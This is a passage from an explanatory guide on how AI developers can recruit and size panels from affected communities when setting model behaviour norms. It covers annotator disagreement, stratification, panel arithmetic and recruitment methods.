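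When an outsider used the n-word, participants wanted the post reported in 325 judgements and left alone in 273, with an alpha of −0.06. Any two participants disagreed about half the time, so the low alpha isn't the kind of artefact that affected pair 2.

Interviews with seven participants suggest some reasons. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as another group's word, reclaimed by cisgender gay men. One interviewee grew up in Nigeria, where people used the f-word more often than the n-word. Others compared the English slurs with those in their first languages, and one described the English f-word as more "chic". The interviewees who had judged the b-word thought older speakers mostly used it as an insult and younger ones were more likely to reclaim it. A developer mapping these communities would have learned to consider gender identity, country of upbringing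 and generation, which the labels "LGBTQIA+" and "a woman" don't show.

The study is too small to show how common any of these views are. Six to nine people judged each word. The paper's account of recruitment says nine people finished the f-word task and six finished the b-word task, but its results reverse those numbers. Everyone came from networks of people connected with AI, so the pool was highly educated, and the researchers say they don't claim that their findings generalise. But one might expect people with similar jobs and education to agree more than the wider community would, which makes their disagreement more striking.

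Missing context probably explains some of the disagreement, because participants saw only the text of each post. One post said that certain women wanted "a lemonade moment", which one person took as a reference to Beyoncé's album and another found meaningless. Some posts used the f-word to mean cigarettes, and at least one used the b-word for a dog. But agreement was still poor on the questions about reporting, which specified whether the author belonged to the group. People might have agreed more if they had also seen the conversation, although the study can't show by how much.

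### What membership predicts

Chance and colleagues recruited only insiders, so their study can't show whether members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. An earlier paper, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), did compare insiders with outsiders. It collected about 40,000 judgements of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women. For each post, three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group. Insiders and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts.

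Outsiders saw more harm than insiders did in posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, but less harm in posts about Asians. So a developer can't correct for a group's absence by telling its staff to be more cautious, since they may already be too cautious about some groups and not cautious enough about others.

With only three people on each side, some of the 27.5% would have appeared even if membership made no difference. The researchers did find statistically significant differences between insiders' and outsiders' ratings, though these were weak for Latinos and Mexicans. Most of the statements also came from a dataset of machine-generated text, and a language model wrote the conversations that the researchers added to some of them. Adding a conversation reduced disagreement over posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other groups.

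Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating insiders' judgements as the standard for detecting toxicity. The later study of slurs gives a reason for caution, because insiders may differ from outsiders on average and still disagree too much among themselves to provide a single standard.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by Google researchers, provides a way to compare these two kinds of disagreement directly. The method divides alpha among a group's members by a similar figure for pairs of one member and one outsider. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle everyone's demographic details many times and see how often the shuffled groups produce an equally extreme figure.

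They applied the method to 350 conversations with a chatbot, which 104 Americans had judged for safety. Neither age nor gender alone produced a significant result, but some combinations of race and gender did:

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino and Latina raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

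The Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to suggest that such a group contains subgroups whose members have more in common with people outside it. For a developer, a ratio well below 1 would suggest that it has missed an important division within the group. The evidence is thin, though. There were only nine Asian women and nine White men, and of the three results in the table, only the one for White men remained significant after a correction for testing many groups. Even the most cohesive groups had alphas far below 0.80, so their members still disagreed a great deal.

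In a second dataset, about 4,300 people from eight world regions rated social media posts for offensiveness. This time, ratings differed by both region and age. A developer therefore can't work out once which divisions within a group matter and reuse the answer for every norm. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest first having a broad pool of people judge a shared set of examples, then using the results to decide whom to recruit for the main work. This resembles the last step of the mapping procedure, but it needs far more people than a developer would normally interview.

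### Choosing strata by trait or by experience

A stratum is a subgroup from which organisers draw a set number of panel members. Most organisations define strata by demographic traits, which makes sense only if those traits are related to how people will judge the norm. Several research teams have tested this by trying to predict individuals' judgements.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 5,002 Americans' ratings of online comments. They trained a model to predict each person's ratings, then added components for the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to the same groups at random. The model never predicted ratings significantly better with the real groups than with the random ones. The title refers to the mistake of inferring something about an individual from a group average. For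 example, women may rate a kind of comment as more toxic on average, but a particular woman may not.

Their model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so demographics may have had little to add. A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), also tested models without this advantage. It trained language models on 147,297 ratings of offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment and intimacy by 2,614 people. When the models had to predict ratings by people who were not in the training data, including age, gender, race and education made almost no difference. For people whose ratings were in the training data, an identifying number helped much more than demographics did. Demographics mainly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, because the combination effectively identified the individual.

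By contrast, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographic details improved predictions of people's ratings, but rater ID numbers did not. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines comments that split raters into opposing camps, and finds that ethnicity and gender consistently help to explain the split, even when a group has few raters. This finding is compatible with weak prediction overall, because a trait may hardly affect most ratings and still separate the two sides on the few comments that people strongly disagree about. Those comments may matter most for a norm.

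How researchers analyse the data also affects what they find. If ten older people each rate fifty comments, treating the 500 ratings as independent evidence about older people exaggerates what is known about them. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) allowed for some individuals giving higher ratings than others. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no trait or attitude of the raters had a reliable effect on its own. In one of them, however, the older the raters were, the more hateful words influenced their ratings. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have hidden some real ones.

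Experience appears to predict differences within a group somewhat better than traits do. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests that someone might make to an AI system. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. These percentages are low partly because much of the variation came from the requests themselves, which ranged from harmless to horrifying. Of the personal characteristics that mattered, having experienced toxicity online was one of the strongest predictors of a higher rating. Education, gender and politics also predicted ratings on their own, but race, income and sexual orientation did not.

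All these studies used fairly general samples, and most asked about fairly general content, so they are weaker evidence about a norm that concerns one group. Nitesh Goyal and colleagues found in 2022 that Black and LGBTQ raters judged comments about their own groups differently from other raters. That supports inviting members of the affected group, but it doesn't show that dividing the group by age and gender will capture the differences inside it.

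A developer should therefore define strata by experience where it can. For the insulin norm, "has no regular access to a clinician" is a better stratum than "earns less than $30,000", because it describes why the norm might hurt someone. Traits are still useful when the interviews show that they divide opinion, or when people are unwilling to disclose the experience. They also help to check recruitment. If every recruit who has rationed insulin is a White graduate in their thirties, the developer has probably recruited only the people who were easiest to reach.

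### What to call autistic people

A developer might want a norm for how its model refers to autistic people. "Autistic person" is identity-first language, and people who prefer it often say autism is part of who they are. "Person with autism" is person-first language, which many professionals learned in training as a way of putting the person before the diagnosis.

Lorcan Kenny and colleagues surveyed 3,470 people in the UK for *Which Terms Should Be Used to Describe Autism?* (2016). Respondents could endorse more than one term. All the groups broadly accepted "on the autism spectrum", but they differed over two of the most common alternatives:

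| Term endorsed | Autistic adults | Parents | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autistic" | 61% | 51% | 38% |
| "Person with autism" | 28% | 22% | 49% |

A developer that consulted only professionals would probably tell its model to say "person with autism", and might add that "autistic" is disrespectful. If it consulted only autistic adults, it would make "autistic" the default. If it consulted only parents, it would choose the same default, though a smaller majority of them would favour it. Parents may still disagree with autistic adults on other questions, such as whether a model should encourage a child to make eye contact.

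The figures for autistic adults also show the danger of turning a majority's preference into a rule for everyone. Thirty-nine per cent of them did not endorse "autistic", so a single representative chosen at random would have had about a two in five chance of steering the developer away from the term. A model that corrected every user who wrote "person with autism" would be correcting a term that more than a quarter of the autistic respondents endorsed.

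Later surveys found a similar pattern in other English-speaking countries. In 2023, Amanda Taboas and colleagues reported that autistic adults in the United States tended to prefer identity-first language, while professionals were more likely to favour person-first language. The same year, Connor Keating and colleagues reported on a survey of 654 autistic adults across several English-speaking countries. Most preferred terms such as "autistic person", though no term suited everyone.

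In a 2023 survey by Riley Buijsman and colleagues, by contrast, 68% of about 1,000 autistic adults in the Netherlands preferred person-first language, as did more than 80% of parents. Younger adults were more likely to prefer identity-first language. A developer that consulted autistic people conscientiously in English and then translated its norm into Dutch would therefore go against the preference of most of the autistic adults in that survey.

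These results support a norm with a separate default for each language ("autistic" in English and the person-first form in Dutch) and an instruction to use whatever term a user chooses for themselves. The map for a panel on this norm would include language, age and whether someone is autistic, a parent or a professional. It would also need to include autistic people who don't speak or who have an intellectual disability. Questionnaires reach few of them directly, so developers mostly hear about their preferences from proxies such as parents.

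The surveys don't settle every case, so a panel still has some to discuss. For example, a mother may ask for help with a letter about her adult son. She calls him "a person with autism" but mentions that he calls himself autistic. The model then has to choose whether to use her term or his in the letter.

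## Setting the panel's size and mix

Once a developer knows roughly what a group disagrees about, it has to decide how many people to consult and how to divide the seats among subgroups. Custom offers little guidance on the number. American juries almost always have twelve members, a tradition that *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) traces to a Welsh king who supposedly chose twelve in 725 to match the Apostles. Probability theory is more useful, as long as the developer is clear about what each calculation measures.

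### Siding with the majority

Suppose that 70% of people who take insulin would accept the draft norm under which a model refers them to a clinician instead of calculating doses, and 30% would reject it. If the developer consults one person at random, she will side with the majority with probability 0.70. On a random panel of five, the majority accepts the norm if three, four or five members do, and the probability of this is:

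10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The table gives the probability that the panel's majority matches the group's, for this group and for one that is more evenly divided.

| Panel size | Group split 70 to 30 | Group split 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

A panel of fifteen people is very likely to identify the majority view in an affected group when that majority is clear, but not much better than chance when it is narrow. This assumes that the developer picks panel members at random and that the members vote before they influence each other.

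A panel that matches the majority may still endorse a bad norm. The Marquis de Condorcet used the same arithmetic in 1785 to study juries, but there the 0.70 would be each juror's chance of being right, while here it is only the share of people who accept a draft. The calculation also counts a mild preference the same as a fear of dying from a wrong dose, and it leaves out people's reasons. If a panel of fifteen votes ten to five for the norm, its most useful output may be the five objections, or a rewording that all fifteen prefer.

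A panel of fifteen is also too small to measure how large the majority is. If 70% of the group accept the norm, the share of a random panel who accept it will typically miss that figure by about 12 percentage points. To get within five points 95% of the time, the developer would have to survey about 320 randomly chosen members of the group.

### The chance of missing a subgroup

A panel can find the majority and still include nobody from a subgroup that the norm would hurt. If a subgroup makes up a share *p* of a large group, each randomly chosen member falls outside it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* members do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of including at least one person from the subgroup is therefore:

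1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

To find the chance of including at least two, the developer also subtracts the chance of including exactly one, which is *kp*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1). The next table shows how many members a random panel needs for a 95% chance of each outcome.

| Subgroup's share of the group | Members needed to include at least one | Members needed to include at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
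| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |

To be fairly sure of including at least one person from a subgroup that makes up a fraction *p* of the affected group, a random panel needs about 3/*p* members. It needs more if several subgroups must all be included. If a group consists of five equal subgroups, a random panel of 14 has a 96% chance of including any particular one but only a 79% chance of including all five. Raising the chance of including all five to 95% takes 21 members.

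There are two good reasons to want more than one person from each subgroup. The first is that a single member can't show how people in the subgroup disagree. If the subgroup splits 70 to 30 on a norm, two randomly chosen members will disagree 42% of the time, and a group of three will include a disagreement 63% of the time. The second reason is that people drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) presents dropout rates from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, which tend to be substantially higher among financially and socially marginalised groups. If each member from a subgroup has a one in four chance of leaving, a panel with two such members has a one in sixteen chance of losing both.

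A developer has to select members deliberately, rather than purely at random, when it can't convene a panel as large as the table requires for the smallest subgroup it needs to hear from. A random panel of twelve has a 95% chance of including a subgroup only if that subgroup makes up at least 22% of the group. Most subgroups of concern to a developer are smaller than this, so it has to reserve seats for them.

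A panel can't reserve a seat for every combination of traits, because the number of quotas can grow exponentially with the number of traits, as Ebadian and Micha point out in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024). A developer with twelve seats can probably manage three or four strata.

### What strata add

Reserving seats also makes the panel's overall balance more reliable. For example, a group might have two subgroups, one with 60% of the members and the other with 40%. If 90% of the larger subgroup and 20% of the smaller one support a rule, support in the whole group is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%.

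If the developer draws ten people at random from the whole group, the share of the panel that supports the rule has this variance:

(0.62 × 0.38)/10 = 0.0236

If it instead draws six people at random from the larger subgroup and four from the smaller, the variance is:

(6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.8)/10² = 0.0118

Stratifying halves the variance here, so ten people drawn from strata estimate the group's support as precisely as twenty drawn from the whole group. The typical error falls from 15 percentage points to 11. The error falls because the number of people from each subgroup is fixed, and chance affects only which people are chosen. If support were 62% in both subgroups, dividing the seats between them would not reduce the error.

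Even a perfect estimate of 62% support would be a poor summary of this group, because four fifths of the smaller subgroup oppose the rule. The developer should report the two subgroups separately, although six people and four people are too few to give a trustworthy percentage for either.

Using strata seldom does any harm. In *No Stratification Without Representation*, Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019) studied how well a panel chosen by lottery (sortition) represents people who share a hidden feature, such as an opinion unknown to the organisers. They proved that strata can increase the variance in the number of seats these people get by a factor of at most (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k*), where *n* is the size of the group and *k* the size of the panel. The proof requires that seats are rounded in a particular way and that each stratum is large enough to deserve at least one seat. The factor is practically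 1 for a country and only 1.04 for a panel of twelve from a language community of 300.

How much stratification helps depends on the choice of strata. Benadè and his co-authors tested random combinations of 14 characteristics, including age, religion and party, on two years of American survey data. On average, a panel of 50 stratified this way was as representative as a simple random panel of 51.5 in one year and 54 in the other, though a few unusually good combinations raised the second figure. One of the researchers then designed strata by hand after seeing how a few political attitudes varied across the population. His strata also improved representation on attitudes he hadn't seen, by the equivalent of several extra seats, and did clearly better than strata based on gender and race.

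Demographic strata ensure balance only on those demographics. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, which recommended legalising abortion, had 99 members. Gölz noted in a 2019 blog post that about 15% of random panels of that size would have included 45 women or fewer. Such a panel would have been hard to defend to the public.

Demographic balance doesn't guarantee a balance of views on the matter under discussion. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) drew panels of 40 from a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents, using each selection method 250 times, and compared each panel's mix of concern about climate change with the pool's. For simple random panels, matching the pool would have required replacing an average of 3.8 of the 40 members. Quotas for seven demographic characteristics left the figure at 3.8. Adding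 quotas for political party reduced it only to 3.6, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated. Quotas for climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

This result supports stratifying by whatever divides people's judgements, but a developer can't always copy the method. British adults could say how worried they were about the climate because they had been hearing about it for years. Benadè and colleagues argue that organisers can't stratify directly by informed opinion, since people form it during the discussion. Most people with diabetes don't have an informed opinion about chatbots calculating doses, but they can say whether they have regular access to a clinician.

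### Fifteen people who are worth three

The calculations so far treat each member as an independent source of information. Suppose the developer instead recruits all fifteen members of its insulin panel through one online forum, whose users read the same posts and have persuaded each other over the years. Their judgements will be correlated. If every pair of members has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the panel's average is 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent members. The effective panel size, meaning the number of independently chosen members who would carry as much information, is therefore:

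*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.3, the fifteen forum users provide as much information as 15/5.2, or about three, independently chosen people. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. In a group split 70 to 30, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, and two people from the same forum would agree 71% of the time at this correlation.

Inviting more people from the forum hardly helps. Thirty would be equivalent to 3.1 independent members, and no number could be equivalent to more than 1/*ρ*, or 3.3. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found the same pattern in a general model of decision-makers combining estimates from several sources. A set of dependent sources was equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each additional source could fall very quickly.

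Recruiting from more places helps much more. If the developer took three people from each of five unrelated networks, with the same correlation inside each network, the fifteen would be worth about nine independent members. A developer will rarely know *ρ*, so it can't calculate a real panel's exact effective size. But it can ask each member how they heard about the panel and which other members they know. It should worry if most of them give the same answer.

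Effective panel size matters less for claims that a particular harm exists. Fifteen people from one forum might describe fifteen different ways the norm could hurt someone, and each account would be useful. They would still miss any harm that nobody there had experienced, such as harm to people who can't read well enough to use the forum.

### Errors that size does not reduce

Correlation between members' views makes a larger panel less useful than it looks. Bias in who receives or accepts an invitation is worse, because it can persist no matter how large the panel is.

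Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are an example, because official records later showed the true figures. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that by May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 overestimated it by 14. In India, an online survey with a typical sample of 25,000 had an average error of 37%, while a designed survey of about 2,700 had one of 14%, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*.

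Even a bias that sounds mild can make a large sample very inaccurate. Suppose the developer posts an online form about its insulin norm, and the group has a million members, 30% of whom oppose the norm. Opponents are twice as likely to respond, so 1.6% of them fill in the form, compared with 0.8% of supporters. The developer receives 10,400 answers, 46% of them from opponents, which is 16 points too high. *Missing data as data* defines the effective size of a self-selected sample as the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of eight people would typically be off by about 16 points, so the effective size of the developer's sample is about eight.

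Weighting the answers by age or region might remove some of the error, but only if those traits help explain why opponents were keener to respond. A panel of fifteen volunteers from the same form would have the same bias and much more random error.

### The cost of a wrong decision

Some of a panel's mistakes matter more than others. Picking the less popular of two nearly identical wordings, for example, does little harm. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest choosing a subset of stakeholders whose feedback would align a model about as well as feedback from all of them. Metric distortion measures how far a panel might fall short of that aim.

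Researchers who use this measure represent people and possible norms as points in a space. The distance between a person and a norm measures how poorly the norm suits that person, and a norm's total distance is the sum of its distances from everyone in the group. Distances must obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Metric distortion is the expected total distance of the chosen norm divided by the total distance of the best norm, for the arrangement of people and norms that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 would mean the panel always did as well as the whole group could.

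Suppose each person in the insulin group loses nothing if the developer makes the decision they favour and loses 1 if it makes the other. The total loss per 100 people is 30 if the developer adopts the norm and 70 if it rejects it. One randomly chosen decider adopts it with probability 0.7, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42, which is 1.4 times the lowest possible loss. The ratio falls to 1.22 for a majority vote of a random panel of five, and to 1.07 for a panel of fifteen.

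A single decider does worse in other cases. Suppose each of 100 people has a favourite wording that gives them a loss of 1 and everyone else a loss of 3, while a compromise gives everyone a loss very slightly above 1. Whoever the developer picks will choose their own favourite, for a total loss of 1 + 99 × 3 = 298, compared with just over 100 for the compromise.

In *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, Anshelevich and Postl (2015) proved that if a lottery gives all *n* members of a group the same chance of deciding, the distortion is at most 3 − 2/*n*, which is 2.98 for a group of 100. This limit is lower when people care much more about their first choice than about their second. If everyone has an option that suits them perfectly, as in the insulin example, the limit falls to 2 − 2/*n*.

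This is a surprisingly good guarantee for a single person, but it depends on the lottery, so it doesn't apply to a widow who comes to the developer's attention by complaining or to an expert the developer already knows.

Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, extended the analysis to panels. They assumed that everyone selected accepts and that the panel picks the option with the lowest total cost to its own members. They proved that the distortion of a panel of *k* people is at most 3 − 2*k*/*n* under any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a place.

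The proof compares the panel's choice with the best option for the group. The panel's members, taken together, prefer their choice, so the distance between the two options is at most twice the members' average distance from the best option. Nobody outside the panel can lose more than the distance between the two options. Because everyone in the group has the same chance of being on the panel, the panel's average distance from the best option is expected to equal the group's.

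Giving everyone an equal chance of selection doesn't by itself make a large panel better than a small one. A developer could toss a coin to choose between two factions and invite every member of the chosen one. Each person would have a 50% chance of a place, but the panel would always be one-sided. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the distortion could then be close to 2, even though half the group had a seat.

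They obtained a much better guarantee for a simple random draw, in which every possible panel is equally likely. If there are *m* options to choose from, the expected total cost is at most 1 + *ε* times the best possible when the panel has at least this many members, rounded up to a multiple of three:

(12.5/*ε*²) × ln(144*m*/*ε*)

With two options, a panel of 72 people is enough to guarantee an expected cost of at most twice the minimum (*ε* = 1). Guaranteeing at most one and a half times the minimum takes 318 people, and coming within 10% takes almost 10,000. With ten options, the 318 rises to 399. The size of the group doesn't appear in the formula, so a developer drawing a panel from ten million people needs no more members than one drawing from ten thousand.

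These numbers are large enough for the worst possible arrangement, so a much smaller panel may be sufficient. The panel of fifteen in the insulin example comes within 7% of the best cost. For panels of ten or twenty, the theorem mostly shows how different choices affect the size required. The developer can put a few more draft wordings to a panel without making it much larger, but halving the permitted error requires more than four times as many people.

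Caragiannis and colleagues also considered a developer that chooses its panel by a fixed rule instead of a lottery. For any such rule, some arrangement gives a distortion of almost 5 if the panel is small compared with the group. In their example, the panel's members look no different from anyone else on the characteristics the organisers can see, but they narrowly prefer an option that everyone else strongly dislikes. The organisers cannot know this in advance. A developer that reserves seats should therefore still draw people at random within each stratum where it can.

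The guarantee for a simple random draw is an average over all the panels the lottery could produce, and a few of them would be terrible. If a group of 1,000 contains five dissenters, a lottery for five seats could pick exactly those five, and the option they favour might be 199 times as bad for the group as the best one. The chance is about one in eight trillion, but less extreme cases are more likely. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a lottery that draws members from clusters of similar people can prevent the worst cases. With at least three members, no panel it selects can choose an option more than 127 times as bad for the group as the best one. That limit is too high to be reassuring, but it doesn't grow with the size of the group.

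The clustered lottery also did better on average than a simple one in tests with survey data from Austria and the United States. But the tests assumed that people with similar characteristics, such as sex and education, want similar things. The studies of how people rate online comments give good reason to doubt this.

Brustle and colleagues question the assumption that a panel will find the best option for its own members. Members may run out of time or bargain strategically, and the option with the lowest total cost may be unfair to some of them. For panels that divide a budget among projects, they proved that if a large enough random panel makes a choice that is nearly the best for its own members, the choice will also be nearly the best for the population. A similar result holds for choices that are fair to the panel's members. The required panel size again doesn't depend on the size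 of the population.

### Dividing the seats

Minimising the total burden can also be the wrong standard for a behaviour norm. Suppose that forbidding dose calculations slightly inconveniences 95 people, a burden of 1 each, while allowing them puts a burden of 10 on each of five people with eating disorders. The total burden is 95 if the calculations are forbidden and 50 if they are allowed, so a panel that minimised the total would allow them. A panel that minimised the largest burden on any one person, an alternative Caragiannis and colleagues mention, would forbid them.

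How the developer divides the seats affects which of these considerations gets a proper hearing. The table shows three ways to divide twelve seats among invented subgroups, which for simplicity don't overlap.

| | Regular access to a clinician | No regular access | Eating disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Proportional seats | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Equal seats | 4 | 4 | 4 |
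| Extra seats for those most harmed | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Proportional seats suit distribution claims, because the balance of the panel roughly matches the balance of the group. They also give each member of the group a similar chance of a place, which is easy to defend. Benadè and colleagues mention another advantage. A pollster who interviews too many people of one kind can reweight the answers afterwards, but nobody can reweight a person's influence on a discussion. The disadvantage is that one person has to speak for everyone with an eating disorder, in a room where nine of the other eleven members have little reason to think about the problem. Twelve people are also too few to give a reliable percentage, however the developer divides the seats.

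Equal seats are better for comparing subgroups and for learning how opinions differ within each one. The developer shouldn't report the panel's raw vote as the group's opinion, but it can weight the results. In the earlier example of a 62% average, five seats for each subgroup would give an expected raw vote of 55%. Multiplying each subgroup's support by its share of the group and adding the results restores the expected 62%, with a variance of 0.0116, slightly lower than with proportional seats. Equal seats make the weighted estimate less precise when one subgroup is tiny. If the subgroups contain 95% and 5% of the group and opinion splits evenly in both, equal seats nearly double the estimate's variance.

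Giving extra seats to the people a norm could harm most is most useful for establishing that something happens at all. Suppose that one in four people with diabetes and an eating disorder has used a chatbot to work out how much insulin to skip. A panel with one randomly chosen member of that subgroup has a 25% chance of including someone who has done this, while a panel with five has a 76% chance. Five people can also work on a remedy together, such as a norm that lets the model calculate doses unless the conversation contains signs that someone is skipping insulin to lose weight. That could be better for everyone than either of the developer's original options.

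A developer that gives extra seats to the people most at risk has to decide who they are before the panel meets, and it may get this wrong. It should base the decision on its interviews and leave a seat or two for people who don't fit any of its categories. It should also avoid settling the norm by a vote, since five of the twelve votes would come from 5% of the group. If it needs to know how many people share a concern the panel raises, it can survey a random sample of the group.

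None of the three arrangements would justify a claim that the affected group consented to the norm. Five people with eating disorders have no more authority than one to accept it on behalf of everyone else who has an eating disorder. A delegate authorised by the group could accept it for them, but that requires only one seat.

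## Finding and choosing the members

After dividing a panel's seats among subgroups, a developer has to find people to fill them. It can ask its contacts for names, ask organisations to nominate members, advertise, hold a lottery, or let the group elect its representatives. The method it chooses largely determines who joins the panel.

### Personal referral

To fill the insulin panel by referral, the developer's staff would write to a few people they know who take insulin, invite those who seem suitable, and ask each of them to suggest others. This takes a week or two and requires little besides staff time. In 74 of the 80 participatory AI projects that Delgado and colleagues analysed, the project leads chose most of the participants. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Another regretted starting with people who were easy to contact, because the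 team had left out those it most wanted to benefit.

People who know somebody at an AI company are likely to be better educated and more comfortable with technology than most people who take insulin. The developer can watch for this bias by recording who suggested whom. If most of the referrals trace back to one or two people, the panel probably has few independent views.

Respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, makes referral less dependent on the first few contacts. Each recruit receives a few coupons, often three, to pass to other members of the group. The limit stops one popular person from filling the panel with friends, and the chains of referrals can grow long enough to reach people the first recruits have never met. The method suits groups that appear on no list, such as undocumented migrants, but it misses anyone who has no ties to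 others in the group.

### Nomination by organisations

A developer can reach many people at once by recruiting through organisations. It lists the charities and associations that serve people with diabetes, describes the seats it needs to fill, asks each for several candidates, and chooses among them. It should allow at least a month and pay the organisations for their work. People may trust an invitation from a charity more than one from a company, but the charity may nominate its own staff or its most confident members.

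The political scientist Dara Strolovitch studied a closely related problem in the United States. Strolovitch, in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, describes how she surveyed 286 national advocacy organisations in 2000 and interviewed officers at 40 of them. The organisations represented groups such as women, people of colour and people on low incomes. She asked each one how active it had been, on a scale from 1 to 5, on four issues that affected different parts of its constituency:

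| Whom the issue affects | Women's organisations | Economic justice organisations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | Social Security | Social Security |
| The organisation's constituents, about equally | Violence against women | Welfare reform |
| An advantaged subgroup | Affirmative action in higher education | The minimum wage |
| A disadvantaged subgroup | Welfare reform | Public funding for reproductive health services |

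Most organisations did much less about the issue affecting a disadvantaged subgroup than about the one affecting an advantaged subgroup, even when the first issue affected more people. Women's organisations, for example, did far more about affirmative action than about welfare reform. Of the 66 economic justice organisations, only eight did anything about funding for reproductive health services, and their average activity was 1.16. Officers often assumed that another organisation would take up such an issue, or that their other campaigns would eventually benefit everyone. One director said his organisation simply signed on to "other people's stuff".

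Funding for reproductive health includes funding for abortion, so some economic justice groups may have avoided the issue because it was controversial. But the general pattern held after Strolovitch controlled for other possible factors. Strolovitch's *Intersectional Advocacy and Activism in Time and Under Stress* cites many later studies with similar findings.

She measured campaigning, so her results are only indirect evidence about whom these organisations would nominate for a panel. Still, a diabetes charity that does little for people who ration insulin probably doesn't hear much from them. The developer can ask the charity how many of its members ration insulin and what it did for them last year. A vague answer is a warning sign, and so is a list of nominees who are all staff or other professionals.

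*Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, a short summary by Strolovitch for the Scholars Strategy Network, describes how some organisations correct for this bias. They adopt rules that move disadvantaged members' issues up the agenda, appoint leaders from those subgroups, and build strong ties with local groups. A developer may do better to ask the local groups directly for nominations.

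*The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes a panel that Google built from the leaders of outside organisations. The panel began work in 2019, and its first members were mostly directors, professors and researchers in fields such as education, law, health equity and criminal justice. Google looked for people who worked on fairness or equity, could analyse evidence, and would together cover a wide range of issues. Product teams brought their models or ideas to the panel, and members told them whom these might harm. Google paid the members but gave them no veto.

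Smith-Loud and colleagues argue that such experts bring both lived experience and specialised knowledge, and are "credible, reliable, and available for immediate use". They also claim that a relationship lasting years builds trust, which members may pass on to their communities. In one session, a team wanted the group to validate its methods for estimating users' demographic traits. The members raised the more basic question of whether people trusted a large technology company to hold such data at all.

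This was useful advice, and a panel of ordinary users might not have given it. But Google employees and roundtable members wrote the evaluation together and didn't compare the group's advice with anyone else's. They also write that the severity of a harm can only be understood from the viewpoint of those who experience it. Their selection criteria don't ensure that the group includes this viewpoint, because a director of criminal justice research can know a great deal about risk scores without a judge ever having used one in her own case. A developer could invite such leaders for their expertise and ask them to help find people with first-hand experience for the other seats.

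### Open calls

In an open call, the developer publishes a description of the panel, invites people to apply through a form, and selects members from the applicants. Publishing the form takes little work, but staff then have to sort through the applications and check that applicants belong to the group, since a paid panel will attract some who don't.

Open calls tend to attract people with free time, confidence and strong opinions. The developer can compare applicants with health statistics on people who take insulin, and ask applicants on the form what they think of the draft norm. If nearly every applicant feels strongly about the question, but the developer's interviews suggested that most people had never considered it, the call has mostly reached campaigners.

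Choosing the best applications would add another bias, towards people who write well. The developer can avoid this by drawing lots among the applicants.

### Lotteries with quotas

Citizens' assemblies are panels of randomly chosen people who deliberate on public policy. Organisers usually select members by a two-stage lottery. First, they invite a large random sample, and those willing to serve join a pool and report their traits. The organisers then draw a panel from the pool so that it meets quotas for traits such as age and education.

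Average response rates are typically between 2% and 5% (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*). If the developer wants 120 volunteers for its twelve seats and 3% of people respond, it has to invite 4,000 people who take insulin. Without a list of them, it would have to invite 200,000 adults at random if one adult in fifty took insulin. A lottery is therefore practical mainly when a clinic network can forward the invitations or a survey company already knows who takes insulin.

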